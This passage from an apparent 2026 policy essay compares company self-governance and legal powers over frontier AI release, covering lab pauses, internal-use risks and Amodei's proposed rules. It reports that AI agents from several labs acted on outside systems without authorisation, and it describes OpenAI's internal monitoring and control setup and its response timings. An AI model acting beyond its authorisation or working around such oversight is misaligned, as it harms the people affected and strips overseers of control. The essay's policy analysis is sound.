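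Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had disclosed one to investors in October and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus also listed the costs of safety measures among the risks to the business. Investors now own part of a company whose managers may have to choose between safety and revenue, and they have been warned that the managers may choose safety. It is unknown whether investors will accept this for longer than six weeks.

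### Models still inside the company

In 2026, agents from several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, acted on outside systems without authorisation. Bloomberg describes the models involved as test versions, so restricting what customers could use would not have stopped them. A tier that governs release does not cover a model already running inside the company. Employees may use such a model for months before the public does, often with fewer safeguards, and a thief who copied its weights would get all its capabilities.

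OpenAI responded with controls on its own use. It isolated untrusted code, removed permissions that staff and programs did not need all the time, and extended its monitoring. Small classifiers inspect activity inside the model at every step of its output and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Even if everyone meets both deadlines, an agent could do a lot of damage in that hour. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, according to Help Net Security.

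These controls were not enough by themselves. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models again and resumed only after cutting off their internet access (Bloomberg). Before expanding its internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company also built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them (Infobae).

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for self-improvement. This ability matters most inside the company, where the model can help build its successor. Anthropic is testing a rule to address this problem. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. This gives people some time to study the model before it affects the next one. Safety and security work can continue during the wait, but Anthropic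 itself decides which projects count as safety work. Tech Trenches compares the rule to an instruction that a coding agent is free to ignore.

In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the proposed remedy is a law that applies before release. The fullest summary, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), lists five principles:

- Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before general release.
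- A government agency, or a third party it approves, would test and audit models. If the risk was unacceptable, the authorities could block a release or stop training and use inside the company, following a clear procedure.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait.
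- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could halt the training or deployment of any that did not.

This proposal would cover internal use more clearly than FLI's table, which lists requirements for training and deployment but does not mention a company's use of its own model. FLI's deployment requirements would apply to that use only if regulators counted it as deployment.

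### Leaving the decision to companies

A company knows its model better than anyone else and can act within hours. Amodei argues that a company can also improve its competitors' behaviour, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who like one of Anthropic's safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for a company in the lead, though he admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

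According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of its several-month lead. OpenAI's August measures also caused significant costs and delays to its research.

FLI replies that competition will eventually push companies to abandon voluntary commitments to avoid falling behind. The change to Anthropic's scaling policy is good evidence for this, since the company dropped its promise to pause while the race was speeding up. The six-week delay in November is evidence against it, but a small test. Company leaders do not claim that they can manage alone. Altman called for shared industry safety standards when he announced OpenAI's pause, and Amodei thinks voluntary commitments are insufficient. He had already warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could produce a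 race to the bottom.

### Legal powers over release

A law can bind every competitor at once, which removes the best excuse for not pausing. Anthropic's worry about losing its lead would matter much less if its rivals had to stop too. A regulator also has no financial stake in the company and can require it to prove claims that outsiders currently have to take on trust.

Governments' powers so far vary a great deal, and the strongest is probably in Europe. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it if it refuses. This lets the Commission reverse a release in the European market, but the company could still run the model in its own offices in California.

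California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state veto a model. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law could affect AI policy well beyond the state. Illinois has legislated for audits, which could help outsiders tell what tier a model has reached, but an audit does not stop anything unless someone has the power to act on the findings.

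The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that companies including Anthropic agreed with President Trump to police their own models. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

Mowshowitz supports audits, tests and evaluators but doubts that they will have much force. He notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps its own policy separately. A less scrupulous company could satisfy the regulator with one document and run itself by another. He also argues that the evaluators now working inside AI companies have received less access than the companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. An evaluator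 who cannot see the most sensitive work may be unable to tell what the newest model can do.

The power to halt training that Amodei proposes would partly answer this objection, since it attaches a consequence to a bad result. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts act after the harm, which is too late for an irreversible disaster.

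### Concentrated power and international limits

Government officials who can stop any company's model could favour their friends, or forbid a capability to everyone else and keep it for their own spies and soldiers. Leaving this decision to a few companies creates similar dangers, and those companies are unelected. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre worries about both arrangements, and about power passing to the AI systems themselves.

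Publishing the weights of powerful models would spread power more widely, but nobody could reverse the decision, and users could strip out the safeguards. Aguirre also doubts that it would spread power very far, because free operating systems have existed for decades and Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market. He would prefer public or non-profit organisations that develop AI under democratic oversight and strict safety rules, with the profits shared more widely. These might reduce the commercial pressure to switch a capability on, though a government that wanted to win a race could still pressure a public laboratory.

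Aguirre thinks no single company or country could safely decide alone whether to switch on the most powerful systems. He argues that even if a superhuman AI obeyed its owner perfectly, other governments would see it as a threat to their existence and would try to steal or destroy it. Competition would also push its owner to hand over more and more decisions to the AI. He concludes that people can keep control only if countries agree not to build such systems, or share control of them through an institution that does not yet exist.

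FLI's Tier 4 applies this idea by making prohibition the default, so the largest systems stay switched off if countries fail to agree. Today, the same failure leaves each company free to build whatever its country's laws allow. FLI, like Aguirre, expects countries to agree out of self-interest. This would be persuasive if governments shared FLI's view of the risk, but a government that expects to keep control of its AI has little reason to agree.

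Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict technology exports to it. The two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might help them contain an accident but would not limit what either can build. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei overstates the worry about authoritarian states, given the size of the American lead. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, because the worry applies only to a pause that leaves those states out.

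Shorter delays may not need China's agreement. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months in general. A wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build its successor would be shorter than that. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate a gap of three to seven months, which leaves less margin. Companies would also have to wait again for each big advance, and the gap could shrink every time if Chinese companies did not wait as well.
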